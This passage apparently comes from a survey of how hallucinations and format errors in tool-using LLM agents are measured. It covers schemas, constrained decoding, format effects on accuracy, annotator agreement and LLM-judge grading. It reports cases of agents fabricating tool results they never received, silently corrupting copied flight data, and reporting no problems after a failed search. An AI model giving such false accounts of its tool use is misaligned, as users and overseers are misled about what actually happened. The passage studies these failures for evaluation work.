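Similar choices affect the scoring of final answers. In *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer questions about long JSON records and scored the answers in three ways. Exact match accepts only the right answer with nothing added, but ignores small differences such as capitalization and spacing. "Contains" also accepts an output that includes the right answer among other text. The third method is an LLM judge, which Kate and colleagues describe as lenient and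 prone to false positives. When the models wrote answers directly, they often added extra text, so they scored lower on exact match than on "contains". Extra text can break the next step if another tool has to read the answer, even though it may not bother a person.

The required format also matters. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports how often models' outputs in JSON, XML and YAML failed to parse. On school mathematics problems, Claude 3 Haiku had parsing errors in 60.1% of its JSON outputs, 1.9% of its XML outputs and none of its YAML outputs. On a medical diagnosis task, the same model had errors in 0.1% of its JSON outputs and 86.7% of its YAML outputs. The model dates from early 2024, but the contrast shows that a format-error rate on one task may be a poor guide to the rate on another. Tam and colleagues also asked Claude 3 Haiku to reformat broken outputs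 from itself and Llama 3 8B, and scores in JSON and YAML improved.

Some evaluators give a badly formatted answer no credit. Wong and colleagues give a zero if the final answer isn't a readable Markdown table or if its columns are wrong, although they accept column names that differ only in wording. An agent that finds all the facts but presents them as a list therefore gets the same score as an agent that finds nothing. They also dropped a plan to test commercial "deep research" systems, which often returned long reports with several tables instead of the single table requested. A zero makes sense if a program needs to read the table, but it understates how useful the answer would be to a person.

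Bandlamudi and colleagues use a different denominator, the test case, and count each class of error at most once per case. In 134 cases with Mistral Large, a 2024 model, they found type errors in 50% of cases, value errors in 33%, missing arguments in 21%, invented arguments in 21%, and no errors of any kind in 11%. These percentages add up to more than 100% because one case can count towards several classes.

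The wording of the test requests also affects these rates. Bandlamudi and colleagues had an LLM judge rate how natural each request sounded, from 1 to 5. Agents made no errors in 92% of the cases rated 2, most of which read like lists of arguments, but in only 65% of those rated 5. A test suite written by software may therefore make agents look more reliable than they would be with real users.

### How the schema changes the hallucination count

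In a simulated aircraft factory, a user asked an agent about quality problems at the bonding station. The station's identifier in the database was S4, but the agent searched for "BOND-1", which did not exist. The search returned nothing, and the agent reported no problems at the station, which actually had the highest rate of quality problems on the line that week.

In *The Semantic Training Gap*, Chethan (2026) measured how often a model fabricates identifiers. Chethan tested Qwen3-32B on 72 queries, using 12 analysis tools across six simulated industries. Each query ran once with identifier fields that accepted any text and once with fields that listed the valid values. An identifier counted as a hallucination if it wasn't in the database. With free text, the model fabricated 31 of 72 identifiers (43%), with rates from 33% to 50% by industry. With listed values, it fabricated none, and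 all 72 results were correct.

The 43% figure may be too low. Chethan's table divides the 72 free-text calls into 31 with fabricated identifiers, 27 valid queries with empty results, and 14 with correct results. The text instead attributes the 27 empty results to fabricated identifiers and says only 14 calls used an identifier that matched the database. If the text is right, up to 58 of the 72 identifiers (81%) did not match.

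The experiment also gave the tools information about each station, such as its possible faults and the regulations that apply to it, at the same time as the listed values, so it did not isolate the effect of the lists. Chethan expects that the lists alone would have prevented most of the fabrications. This seems likely, because a list shows the model the right names and lets the software reject the wrong ones. But Chethan did not test simpler options, such as showing the model a few valid identifiers in the prompt. Five of the six industries had only six stations, so the results may not carry over to a plant with thousands of machines.

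The free-text schema did not indicate that the bonding station was S4. The 43% therefore mostly measures how often the model guesses when it lacks a name, not Qwen3-32B's general hallucination rate. A careful agent could still have looked for the identifier or asked the user.

Better documentation can also reduce errors without changing the schema. When Bandlamudi and colleagues added one example call to each tool's description, type errors fell from 50% to 10% of cases, and invented argument names fell from 21% to 1%. The share of cases with no errors rose from 11% to 76%. Before the change, the model put an email address inside a "requester" field that the tool didn't have. With the example, it used the correct field.

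### Hallucinations that the harness helps to create

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 models on simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The models were supposed to write an action, wait for the result, and write a line beginning "Final Answer" once they had finished. But the harness had no stop sequence, which is text that makes a model stop writing when it appears, so a model could write an action and a final answer in the same output. When that happened, the harness processed the final answer first and ended the run without carrying out the action.

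The user then received a result that no tool had returned, which is fabricated tool use. Gurram examined 469 runs by proprietary models in which no tool ran. In 462 of them, the model wrote an action and a final answer together.

The rate of fabricated tool use ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open model. It was 18% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most of the models date from 2023 to early 2025. Gurram identified the cases with a fixed set of rules, which missed roughly a third of the cases an LLM judge flagged, so the true rates are probably higher.

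These are real hallucinations in the sense that the models wrote down results they had never seen. GPT-4.1 nano fabricated a result in only 0.5% of runs with the same harness. However, a stop sequence after the action would have prevented many of the fabrications by ending the output before the model could invent a result. Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% with its native function-calling interface. Gurram concludes that the rates describe the models in this harness rather than general properties of the models.

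The simulated tools probably did not cause the fabrications. In a smaller test on different tasks, four OpenAI models fabricated results in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

Gurram's harness also caused format errors. The prompt gave each tool's name and purpose but left out the schemas, and it showed the call format with only a placeholder, {"param": "value"}, so the models had to guess the argument names. Some wrote "duration" where the calendar tool required "duration_minutes", and some copied the word "param". Bandlamudi and colleagues would call these hallucinated parameters, but no model could have known the right names from this prompt. When Gurram ran GPT-4o mini again with the schemas in the prompt, malformed calls largely disappeared, and the share of correct runs rose from 28.2% to 54.5%.

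What an agent does after a failed call can determine whether the run counts as a format error or a hallucination. Gurram labels a run a schema error if every call fails the schema check and the agent doesn't claim a result. If the agent reports a result anyway, the run counts as fabricated, because Gurram's rules check for fabrication first. Two models with the same number of bad calls can therefore have very different hallucination rates.

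### What constrained decoding can and cannot prevent

Instead of rejecting bad calls, software can stop the model from writing them. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Constrained decoding sets the probability of each token that would break the schema to zero, and then scales up the rest so that they add up to 1. If V is the set of allowed tokens and p(s) is the original probability of token s, the new probability is

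p_C(s) = p(s) / Z if s is in V, and 0 otherwise

where Z is the total original probability of the tokens in V. Suppose the model has written "DESC" and gives a probability of 0.6 to a closing quotation mark and 0.4 to the word "order". If the schema allows only "ASC" and "DESC", the software removes "order". Z is then 0.6, and the probability of the quotation mark becomes 0.6 / 0.6 = 1.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, use this formula to prove that the method can't lower accuracy under certain conditions. Let Y* be the correct answer, written in T tokens, and let Z₁ to Z_T be the values of Z at each token. The probability of the correct answer under constrained decoding is

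P_C(Y*) = P(Y*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

No Z is greater than 1, so this probability is never lower than P(Y*). If the unconstrained model writes the correct answer 54% of the time, and the Z values multiply to 0.9, the probability rises to 60%. The proof assumes that the schema allows the correct answer and that the model's reasoning before the answer stays the same. It also counts a correct answer in the wrong format as incorrect. An evaluator with a more lenient parser would give the unconstrained model credit for some of those answers, and might find no gain.

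Constrained decoding can enforce only what is in the schema. If the station field allows only S1 to S6, the model can't write "BOND-1", but it can still choose S3 when the user means S4. The same tendency to guess can therefore produce errors that are counted as format errors, counted as hallucinations, or not counted at all.

| Station field | What happens when the model would write "BOND-1" | Likely count |
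|---|---|---|
| Any text | The search runs and finds nothing | A hallucination, if someone checks the identifier |
| Listed values, with a check after the model writes the call | The software rejects the call and can return the valid names | A format error, perhaps followed by a correct call |
| Listed values, with constrained decoding | The model has to write one of the six names | No format error, even if the station is wrong |

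A wrong but valid name may be harder to notice than an invented one. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this kind of failure "wrong answer, valid schema" and treats it as a particular concern for models with fewer than three billion parameters. If the field allowed "unknown", the model could give a valid answer without guessing, although it might still guess.

The schema for a single call doesn't determine how many calls the agent should make. Albayaydh and colleagues cite results for tasks with multiple functions from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool calls. Models in dedicated function-calling modes averaged about 77.5 errors in the number of calls, compared with 21 for models given ordinary prompts.

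Values can also change when an agent copies them from a tool's output into its answer. In *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, Hoang studied a travel agent in commercial use that received a list of flights and had to present it to the user. Hoang compared the answers with the original flight data for 50 queries under four conditions, for a total of 200 trials. In three of the conditions, the model was asked to write out the list as a Markdown table, as a block of JSON, or with a schema that the model provider enforced.

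In the first three conditions, the agent corrupted 11% to 13% of the table cells. It gave wrong times, shortened names and left out rows, without any sign of an error. The enforced schema didn't make the values noticeably more accurate on average, although it worked better on the longest lists, where the other formats could lose data. It also took 1.5 times as long. In the fourth condition, the software sent the flight data straight to the user's screen, so the model couldn't change it.

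Hoang uses a strict standard, faithfulness to the tool's output. A traveller might not mind a shortened airline name, but a wrong departure time could make them miss a flight. The study leaves out the earlier steps of a real request, such as working out what the user wants and searching for flights. It measures copying errors in one product, so the error rate for a complete task could be higher or lower.

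### Do format restrictions make models reason worse?

Tam and colleagues suggested that format restrictions may reduce accuracy even when the output is valid. They compared free-form answers with answers in a requested format and answers in JSON mode, an API setting that guarantees valid JSON. On reasoning tasks, the models generally did worse as the restrictions became tighter. On classification tasks, where the model picks from a set of labels, JSON mode did about as well as the other methods and sometimes better.

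Tam and colleagues report a 38% performance gap between JSON and plain text for Llama 3 8B on a task that asked models to join the last letters of several words. Only 0.15% of the model's JSON outputs had parsing errors, so parsing errors could not explain the gap. Part of JSON's effect came from the order of the fields. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every response on this task, so the reasoning could not inform the answer.

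Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, disputed these findings on behalf of .txt, a company that sells software for structured outputs. According to dylancastillo.co's *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), the company showed that the results for Llama 3 8B came mostly from poor prompts, unfair comparisons and the use of a language model to extract the answers. The dylancastillo.co post still holds, though, that structured outputs can reduce performance. In Tam and colleagues' own test, GPT-4o mini with an enforced schema was less accurate than with free text on the school mathematics problems (91.7% compared with 94.6%) but more accurate on the last-letter task (86.1% compared with 83.1%).

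In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tried to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic questions. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it through constrained decoding lowered accuracy by a further 1.6 points. The models recovered most of the lost accuracy when they answered freely first and then reformatted the answer in a second step.

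The loss was much smaller in newer closed models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano were, on average, slightly more accurate when the prompt asked for a format. Constrained decoding still lowered GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on mathematics by 59.4 points with XML, 28.7 with LaTeX (a typesetting language) and 8.9 with Markdown, but raised it by 2.2 points with JSON.

Nguyen and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about constrained decoding. They tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters, keeping the prompt and expected format the same in each comparison, and found that constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding. In one test, a model had to extract the answer to a last-letter problem from completed reasoning. Constrained decoding raised accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 86.8% to 89.9% for Qwen3.5-9B.

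The two teams agree that the prompt and the choice of format matter more than the decoder. Their disagreement may come largely from how they scored the answers. Lee and colleagues wanted to measure reasoning separately from formatting, so they tried to recover answers from outputs that did not parse, and used an LLM judge for the mathematics questions. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if they could not extract it in the expected format. Constrained decoding prevents such failures, so it looks better under their scoring. Nguyen and colleagues also let models reason freely before the constrained answer in some of their tests, while Lee and colleagues' main comparison required the reasoning and answer in one formatted output.

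Constraints on the reasoning itself may do more harm. *The Constraint Tax* suggests that small models need space to write down intermediate steps, and that a rigid schema can interfere with this. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) tested a model that reviewed and corrected its own answers, and found that accuracy fell from 50% to 38% when the model had to follow a fixed structure. With the structure, the model missed 23 questions it had answered correctly without it, and correctly answered 11 it had missed. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059), and the test covered only one model, so this is weak evidence.

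It is probably safest to let an agent's model reason in ordinary text and to apply the schema only when it writes a tool call or a final answer. An evaluator who requires JSON throughout a run may record fewer format errors but also lower some models' accuracy.

### Format-error rates in recent models

Little has been published on how often the strongest current agents make format errors. The studies above mostly cover small models or models released by 2025. Their error rates vary so much with the setup that an average would not mean much. For example, Granite 4 Small had a tool-call error in 1 of 30 runs on Roig's directory task and in about 8 of 30 on the text-file task.

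Constrained decoding rules out most simple syntax errors, so they are probably rare in agents that use it. In 2025, Kate and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 almost always wrote working code for reading JSON. Their mistakes were in interpreting the question or the data, and no model in the study got much more than three quarters of the answers exactly right.

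## Do people agree on which outputs are hallucinations?

People usually agree when they use a narrow rule to check an answer against a known truth. They agree less often when they have to grade how serious an error is, choose its type or find the step where it began. Much of the evidence comes from summaries and question answering, because few researchers have published agreement figures for agent runs.

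### Comparing an answer with a known truth

Some of the highest agreement comes from HalluScore, a collection of Arabic questions chosen because they tend to make models hallucinate. In *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026), two annotators who had verified answers and supporting evidence labelled 14,059 model answers. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.94 to 0.98 across the 17 models tested. The annotators counted an invented or unsupported claim as a hallucination only if the model presented it as fact, and they counted a hedged wrong answer as an ordinary error.

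Even when annotators know the right answer, they need a rule for judging responses that accept a false premise. One question in the dataset is when Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, but he graduated from the University of Damascus, in 1945. A model answered "In the year 1945", and the dataset labels this a hallucination, presumably because the answer accepts the false premise. A grader who compared only the dates would have marked it correct.

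The closest equivalent for agents is Liu and colleagues' yes-or-no label, which depends on whether a run's final answer matches the reference answer. Their annotators initially agreed on 98.9% of these labels. If each annotator marked 64% of runs as hallucinated, the share in the final dataset, chance agreement would be about 54% and kappa about 0.98. But the annotators were mostly comparing one answer with another, so their agreement shows that they could tell whether an answer was wrong. They might have agreed less about whether the agent had made something up.

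Agreement was somewhat lower in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026). Annotators judged whether specific claims were true, and turned to Wikipedia or a web search when the reference answer wasn't enough to decide. A second annotator independently labelled 300 answers and agreed with the first on 271 (90.3%), for a kappa of 0.808. The outside searches may not explain the whole gap, because the material was also different.

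### Judging severity, type and origin

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, asked 11 annotators to mark unsupported passages in summaries by ten models of the time. They used three labels for these passages:

- **Unwanted:** the source contradicts the claim, or the claim is neither supported by the source nor true.
- **Benign:** the source doesn't support the claim, but world knowledge, common sense or logic does, so a reader would accept it.
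- **Questionable:** people could disagree about whether it is a hallucination at all.

A summary with no marked passages was "consistent". Otherwise, it took the worst label the annotator gave any part of it, from "benign" to "questionable" to "unwanted". Agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.748 for the consistent and unwanted classes. It fell to 0.679 when benign summaries were grouped with consistent ones, and to 0.58 when "questionable" became a third class. Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed, so agreement on ordinary summaries would probably be higher.

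The severity labels also affect how models rank. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the fourth-lowest rate of the ten models, 49%, when only unwanted hallucinations counted. When questionable and benign ones counted too, its rate was 84%, tied for seventh-lowest.

People can also disagree about severity in agent runs. Four annotators scored runs for helpfulness from 0 to 3 for *AgentBoundary* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that use tools. Pairs of annotators gave the same score 49.6% of the time and were within one point 68.2% of the time, so they differed by at least two points in nearly a third of comparisons. Helpfulness is a broader judgement than hallucination, but a grader who has to decide how much a false report matters faces a similar problem.

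Liu and colleagues' annotators agreed less on the category of a hallucination and the step responsible than on the yes-or-no label. They initially agreed on the category 81.9% of the time and on the step 77.9% of the time. Agreement on the step was highest for tool-use tasks (85.4%) and lowest for general-assistant tasks (69.2%). Annotators had to trace each error back to its root, and two people can choose different steps in the same series of errors.

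Agreement falls from 98.9% to 77.9% partly because there are more answers to choose from. The trajectories average 7.6 steps. If the annotators' choices were spread evenly over these steps, they would agree by chance about 13% of the time, and the chance-corrected figure would be about 0.75, still well below the 0.98 for the yes-or-no label.

Annotators might have agreed even less without help. Liu and colleagues gave their annotators a suggested explanation of where the run went wrong, in addition to the model-written solution. Two people checking the same suggestion are more likely to choose the same step than two people working without one.

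HalluTruthQA, the other dataset in *Halluscoring 2026*, shows a similar but smaller decline. Kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer contained a hallucination, 0.86 for its broad type and 0.80 for its finer type.

Choosing a hallucination's type can be fairly easy when the evidence points to it directly. In a study by Shan and colleagues, two of the researchers inspected the workspace before each suspect tool call and labelled the false assumption, such as that a file existed or a package was available. They agreed on 95.6% of 9,595 calls and reported a kappa of 0.869. These two figures imply chance agreement of about 66%. However, the published shares of the four broad categories imply only about 39%, which would give a kappa near 0.93. The reported kappa may cover a slightly different decision. Agreement was high either way, which makes sense because error messages often name the missing item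 and the two annotators had developed the categories together.

*Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) made the task easier in a different way, by using a language model to plant one error in each text and showing annotators the original beside the edited version. Kappa ranged from 0.74 in Hindi to 0.83 in English. Someone grading an agent run has no clean copy to compare it with and doesn't know how many errors the run contains.

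### Percentages, kappa and alpha are different scales

In *AgentBoundary*, annotators agreed on 98.6% of flags for obvious tool misuse, such as calling a tool that wasn't available. If each annotator had flagged just 1% of cases, this would correspond to a kappa of only about 0.3.

Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, corrects for chance, but it works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. It compares the disagreement observed, D_o, with the disagreement expected by chance, D_e:

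α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Kappa and alpha can be close when two people label the same items. In *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark of ride-hailing agents, two annotators judged tool use in 23 pairs. Their raw agreement was 78.3%, with a kappa of 0.658 and an alpha of 0.663. All three figures describe the same judgements, so the 78.3% doesn't indicate better agreement than the kappa or alpha.

Even two chance-corrected figures with the same value can come from very different tasks. *HalluVerse25* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.748 for English, the same number as Bao and colleagues' alpha for clear cases. But its two annotators compared an original sentence with an edited one, while Bao and colleagues' annotators searched whole summaries for errors. Other kappas, such as those Badave and colleagues report, compare an LLM judge with human annotators, so they don't measure agreement between people.

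Agreement tends to look worse when annotators have to mark the exact words that are wrong. Huang, He and colleagues (2025), in *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, relabelled the English validation set of a shared task, a competition in which teams built systems to find hallucinated text. They then compared their labels with the official ones, which covered the characters that more than half of the organisers' annotators had marked. The measure was intersection over union:

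IoU = characters that both sides marked / characters that either side marked

Their average IoU was 0.43. The best annotator scored 0.48 and the worst 0.37.

Some of the gap in these figures could come from where people began and ended their marks. If one person marks "in 1945" and another marks only "1945", they have found the same error, but they share 4 of 7 characters, so their IoU is 0.57. The figures therefore don't mean that the team agreed with the official annotators about only 43% of the errors. Huang and colleagues suggest two other causes. They lacked the exact reference material, and they may have followed different guidelines.

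### Three sources of disagreement

People can disagree about whether an output is a hallucination because they use different definitions, because the case is borderline under a shared definition, or because they are missing information. Each cause has a different remedy, so it helps to tell them apart.

Suppose a user asks an agent which version of a library a project uses. The agent can't open the relevant file, so it answers, "It's probably 2.1, but I couldn't check." The project uses 2.3. Under HalluScore's guidelines, this is an ordinary error rather than a hallucination because the agent expressed uncertainty. HalluTruthQA's annotators would probably call it a hallucination, because they counted any answer with at least one incorrect claim. More training wouldn't make the two groups agree, since both would be applying their definitions correctly. The evaluator has to choose one definition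 and state it.

People who share a definition of hallucination can still disagree about borderline cases. Suppose an agent runs a program that stops with exit code 137, and tells the user that the program ran out of memory. The code usually means the system forcibly stopped the program, often, but not always, because of a lack of memory. Two graders might both require a tool result to support every claim, yet disagree about whether the agent may use outside technical knowledge to interpret that result. A more precise rule about outside knowledge would settle many such cases, though probably not all.

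Graders sometimes disagree because they can't see the information they need to apply the rule. Suppose an agent reports that all 42 tests passed, but the saved record cuts off the test output before the final line. One grader assumes the missing part supports the claim, and another marks the claim as fabricated. They need the full output, rather than a better definition, to resolve the disagreement. Graders may also need the agent's instructions to tell whether a check it skipped was required.

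*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) compared human annotators with LLM judges. Three experts labelled 100 trajectories, and each received exactly the information that the judges had, including the completion criteria and a list of changes to the database. Differences in information therefore can't explain their disagreements, although they could all have lacked the same necessary fact.

Shan and colleagues' annotators could inspect a reconstructed workspace, which gave them more evidence than the conversation alone. When the team built a later benchmark from 2,687 suspect calls, they removed 167 because the conditions the calls had supposedly violated had actually been met. A grader who saw only the error message could easily have missed this.

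### Is hallucination inherently subjective?

Bao and colleagues attribute their lower agreement on benign and questionable cases to the "high subjectivity" of borderline hallucinations. The earlier *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024) offers some support for this view. Five annotators judged whether a reference supported each output. The organisers reviewed 200 of the annotations and considered all of them sound, meaning that they could reconstruct the reasoning behind each one. This suggests that people can have sensible reasons for different labels. However, this is a weak test of soundness, because a person can have an intelligible reason for a mistaken label.

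*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the disagreement comes from vague guidelines. Guidelines for earlier benchmarks often didn't specify how much outside knowledge annotators could use. In one of the paper's examples, an article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Annotators who know that the winner receives a green jacket would consider the summary supported, but others would not.

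Ding and colleagues give such sentences their own label. Let D be the document, E be facts about the outside world, and s be a sentence in the summary. The sentence is "Out-Dependent" if

D ⊭ s and (D ∪ E) ⊨ s

where ⊨ means "logically implies". In other words, the document alone doesn't imply the sentence, but the document and outside facts together do. A sentence is fabricated if even the outside facts don't help, provided that it doesn't contradict the document. If a sentence has several readings that would receive different labels, it is ambiguous. The golf fan and the other reader can now choose the same label, even though they started with different knowledge.

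In their dataset of 2,044 sentences, about 9% were Out-Dependent and fewer than 1% were ambiguous. This suggests that most grey areas in summaries come from unstated limits on outside knowledge, and few from ambiguous wording. But the second annotator reviewed the first one's labels, so the dataset doesn't show how often two people would independently choose the same label.

The HalluScore results are better evidence that a clear rule can produce agreement, since a kappa above 0.9 would be hard to reach if every judgement were a matter of taste. But agreement doesn't show that the rule is right. HalluScore and HalluTruthQA treat a hedged wrong answer differently, and annotators reached a kappa above 0.9 with both, so their agreement gives us no reason to prefer one rule to the other.

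The choice can greatly change the rate. In Ding and colleagues' data, 6% of GPT-5's summary sentences were unfaithful and another 16% were Out-Dependent or ambiguous. An evaluator who also counted sentences that rely on outside knowledge and ambiguous sentences as unfaithful could report 22% instead of 6% from the same labels.

Discussion between annotators can also make labels look less contested than they were. Bao and colleagues' annotators first worked alone, and their agreement was as low as 0 in some cases. Discussing their differences raised it significantly, and the published figures come from after this discussion. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), professional linguists judged whether summary sentences were ambiguous, and two experts then made the final decisions. The kappa of about 0.73 describes the final dataset, so it doesn't measure how much the linguists agreed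 at first.

Some of the first-round disagreement comes from oversight, since Bao and colleagues note that even experienced annotators overlook hallucinations. Discussion corrects the mistake when one annotator points out an invented date that another missed, but when they disagree about whether a harmless addition counts as a hallucination, the outcome may only reflect who was more persuasive. Bao and colleagues encouraged annotators to keep their original judgments when they felt confident, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

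Evaluators can avoid some of the problem by publishing the agreement measured before annotators discussed their labels, as Liu and colleagues did. They can also keep the individual labels. *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* recorded the share of annotators who considered each output a hallucination, so a 3–2 vote for hallucination appears as 0.6.

Calling hallucination judgments "inherently subjective" seems too strong. People with the full record should usually agree on whether a tool returned a particular number, because that is a matter of fact. But whether the evaluator should count a true but unsupported addition as a hallucination depends on what the measurement is for, and adding annotators can't settle that.

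### Why agreement doesn't show that labels are correct

Two annotators can agree because they are both right or because they share a mistake. Suppose an agent correctly names a company's new chief executive, but the reference answer still names the previous one. Every annotator who follows the reference will mark the agent wrong. Their kappa could be perfect even though their label is wrong as a judgement of factual correctness.

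Ding and colleagues reviewed labels from *FaithBench* and found possible mistakes that all the annotators shared. In one case, an article described the 46th year of the Booker Prize without giving the date, and a summary called it the 2014 prize. All the original annotators labelled the summary's sentence consistent. Ding and colleagues point out that working out the year takes outside knowledge, so the label should have been "benign" even under the original scheme. In another case, all the annotators labelled a sentence unwanted, although it depended on an ambiguous "its" in the source. Ding and colleagues' own labels are also human judgements, and they thank a colleague for correcting dozens of errors in their dataset.

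Agreement can also rise because researchers remove difficult passages. After a trial run, Bao and colleagues dropped passages that required knowledge of European sports, which some annotators lacked, and passages that contradicted themselves. This was reasonable for a benchmark, but real agents may have to read such passages, and graders would then have to judge the agents' outputs.

Replayed tool calls have sometimes contradicted annotators who agreed with each other, so an outside check can expose errors that a second annotator would miss. Researchers can also mistake agreement with the official labels for accuracy. Huang and colleagues describe their approach as having "better-than-human accuracy" because their best system reached an IoU of 0.57 on the English validation set, compared with 0.48 for their best annotator. These scores show only that the system's marks were closer to the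 official ones. If the official annotators had missed an invented claim, a person who marked it would have lost points.

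## How much does the choice of automatic grader change the hallucination rate?

A human annotator found hallucinations in 44.7% of one set of 300 answers, while automatic graders gave rates from 21% to 96%. These figures are calculated from the error counts in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, in which Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues compared LLM judges and simpler graders with human labels. Much of the spread depends on whether a grader checks an answer against a reference or against the facts. The study covers short questions rather than agent runs. There is less evidence on agents, but in the one agent dataset with comparable figures, the judge also flagged more than people did.

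### Supported by the reference, or true?

Let a be an answer, c a claim in it, and ref the reference answer stored with the question. Valjakka and colleagues define two labels, each of which is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise:

y_faith(a) = 1 if, for some claim c in a, ref ⊭ c

y_fact(a) = 1 if, for some claim c in a, ref ⊨ not c, or c is specific, checkable and false

Here ref ⊨ c means the reference gives enough evidence for claim c. The first label measures faithfulness to the reference and applies if even one claim is unsupported. The second measures factual correctness and applies only if there is a contradiction or a false detail, such as a wrong date or name.

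Suppose a question asks for the capital of France, and the reference is "Paris". The labels y_faith and y_fact are both 0 for "Paris" and both 1 for "Lyon". They are also both 1 for "Paris, founded in 1887", because the date is false even though the main answer is correct. The labels differ when an answer adds something true that the reference leaves out. For example, one question in the study asks which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference is "Melbourne". A model gave the right city but added that it is the capital of the Australian state of Victoria, which makes y_faith 1 and y_fact 0.

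This case comes up often because the references in question-answering datasets may be only a word or two long, while chat models tend to answer in sentences. A faithfulness label would make more sense for a summary, because the source should contain everything in the summary.

### One set of answers, many rates

Valjakka and colleagues drew 300 questions from three datasets, covering trivia, questions that need several facts, and common misconceptions. Three small models from 2024 (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) each answered every question. One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness.

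Seven LLM judges then labelled the same answers. The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicted or didn't support, and ruled out external knowledge. The correctness prompt counted only contradictions and false specific details, and explicitly excluded correct additions. The table gives the hallucination rates for Llama-3-8B's 300 answers and each judge's kappa against the annotator.

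| Judge | Rate, faithfulness prompt | Kappa | Rate, correctness prompt | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 0.306 | 47.0% | 0.779 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.3% | 0.712 | 44.3% | 0.764 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67.0% | 0.530 | 42.7% | 0.756 |
| GPT-5-nano | 59.7% | 0.536 | 43.0% | 0.655 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 57.3% | 0.567 | 40.0% | 0.591 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7% | 0.313 | 47.0% | 0.483 |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.3% | 0.370 | 20.7% | 0.303 |

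The annotator marked 134 of these 300 answers (44.7%) as hallucinated. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 missed only 1 of them but also flagged 110 of the 166 answers that the annotator had passed. In total it flagged 243 answers, or 81.0%, which is 36.3 percentage points above the annotator's rate. With the correctness prompt, it missed 13 and wrongly flagged 20, for a total of 141 answers, or 47.0%, which is only 2.3 points above the annotator's rate.

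A grader's rate depends on its recall R, its false-positive rate F (the share of clean answers that it flags) and the human rate p:

measured rate = R × p + F × (1 − p)

For GPT-5.4 with the faithfulness prompt, the measured hallucination rate is 0.993 × 0.447 + 0.663 × 0.553, or about 0.81. Nearly all of the excess comes from the second term, which counts false positives, so a grader can catch almost every hallucination and still greatly overstate the rate.

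Switching prompts lowered the hallucination rate by only 4 points when Claude Opus 4.7 was the judge, compared with 34 points for GPT-5.4. With the faithfulness prompt, Claude wrongly flagged only 27 answers. GPT-5.4 may have applied that prompt more literally, since it defines unsupported additions as hallucinations, so these results don't show that Claude is the better judge. Valjakka and colleagues didn't identify the cause, and they had no human labels for faithfulness. If faithfulness had been the goal, some of GPT-5.4's 110 false positives would have been correct.

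Llama-3-8B, which was grading its own answers, erred in the opposite direction, missing 85 of the 134 hallucinations with the correctness prompt. Yet all seven judges had passed a check of six simple cases, including a correct answer with a true addition, so trying a judge on a few easy examples would not have revealed the problem.

The simpler graders also disagreed. An entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another, flagged 96.0% of the answers, because a reference such as "Melbourne" rarely implies a whole sentence. A grader based on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, flagged 30.3%. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words, flagged 44.3%.

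BERTScore gave a hallucination rate within half a point of the human rate, but its kappa was only 0.318. It wrongly flagged 50 answers and missed 51 hallucinations, so its errors almost cancelled out. GPT-5.4 and Qwen2.5-7B gave identical rates with the correctness prompt, but GPT-5.4 made 33 mistakes and Qwen made 77. Evaluators therefore can't validate a grader just by comparing its overall rate with the human one.

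The graders' biases differed between models, so some graders changed the ranking. According to the human annotator, Mistral-7B hallucinated the most (51.0%) and Gemma-2-9B the least (38.0%). Llama-3-8B, judging with the correctness prompt, gave Mistral a rate of 12.7%, the lowest of the three models. ROUGE-L also ranked Mistral as the best. GPT-5.4 with the faithfulness prompt ranked the models in the same order as the annotator, but it flagged 297 of Mistral's 300 answers, which leaves little room to measure any improvement.

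### Testing the explanation

The correctness prompt was longer than the faithfulness prompt, with explicit rules and a series of questions for the judge to work through. The improvement could have come from this extra guidance instead of the new criterion. Valjakka and colleagues therefore wrote a detailed faithfulness prompt and a short correctness prompt, and had GPT-5-mini label all 900 answers with each of the four prompts.

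| Criterion | Kappa, short prompt | Kappa, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.409 | 0.305 |
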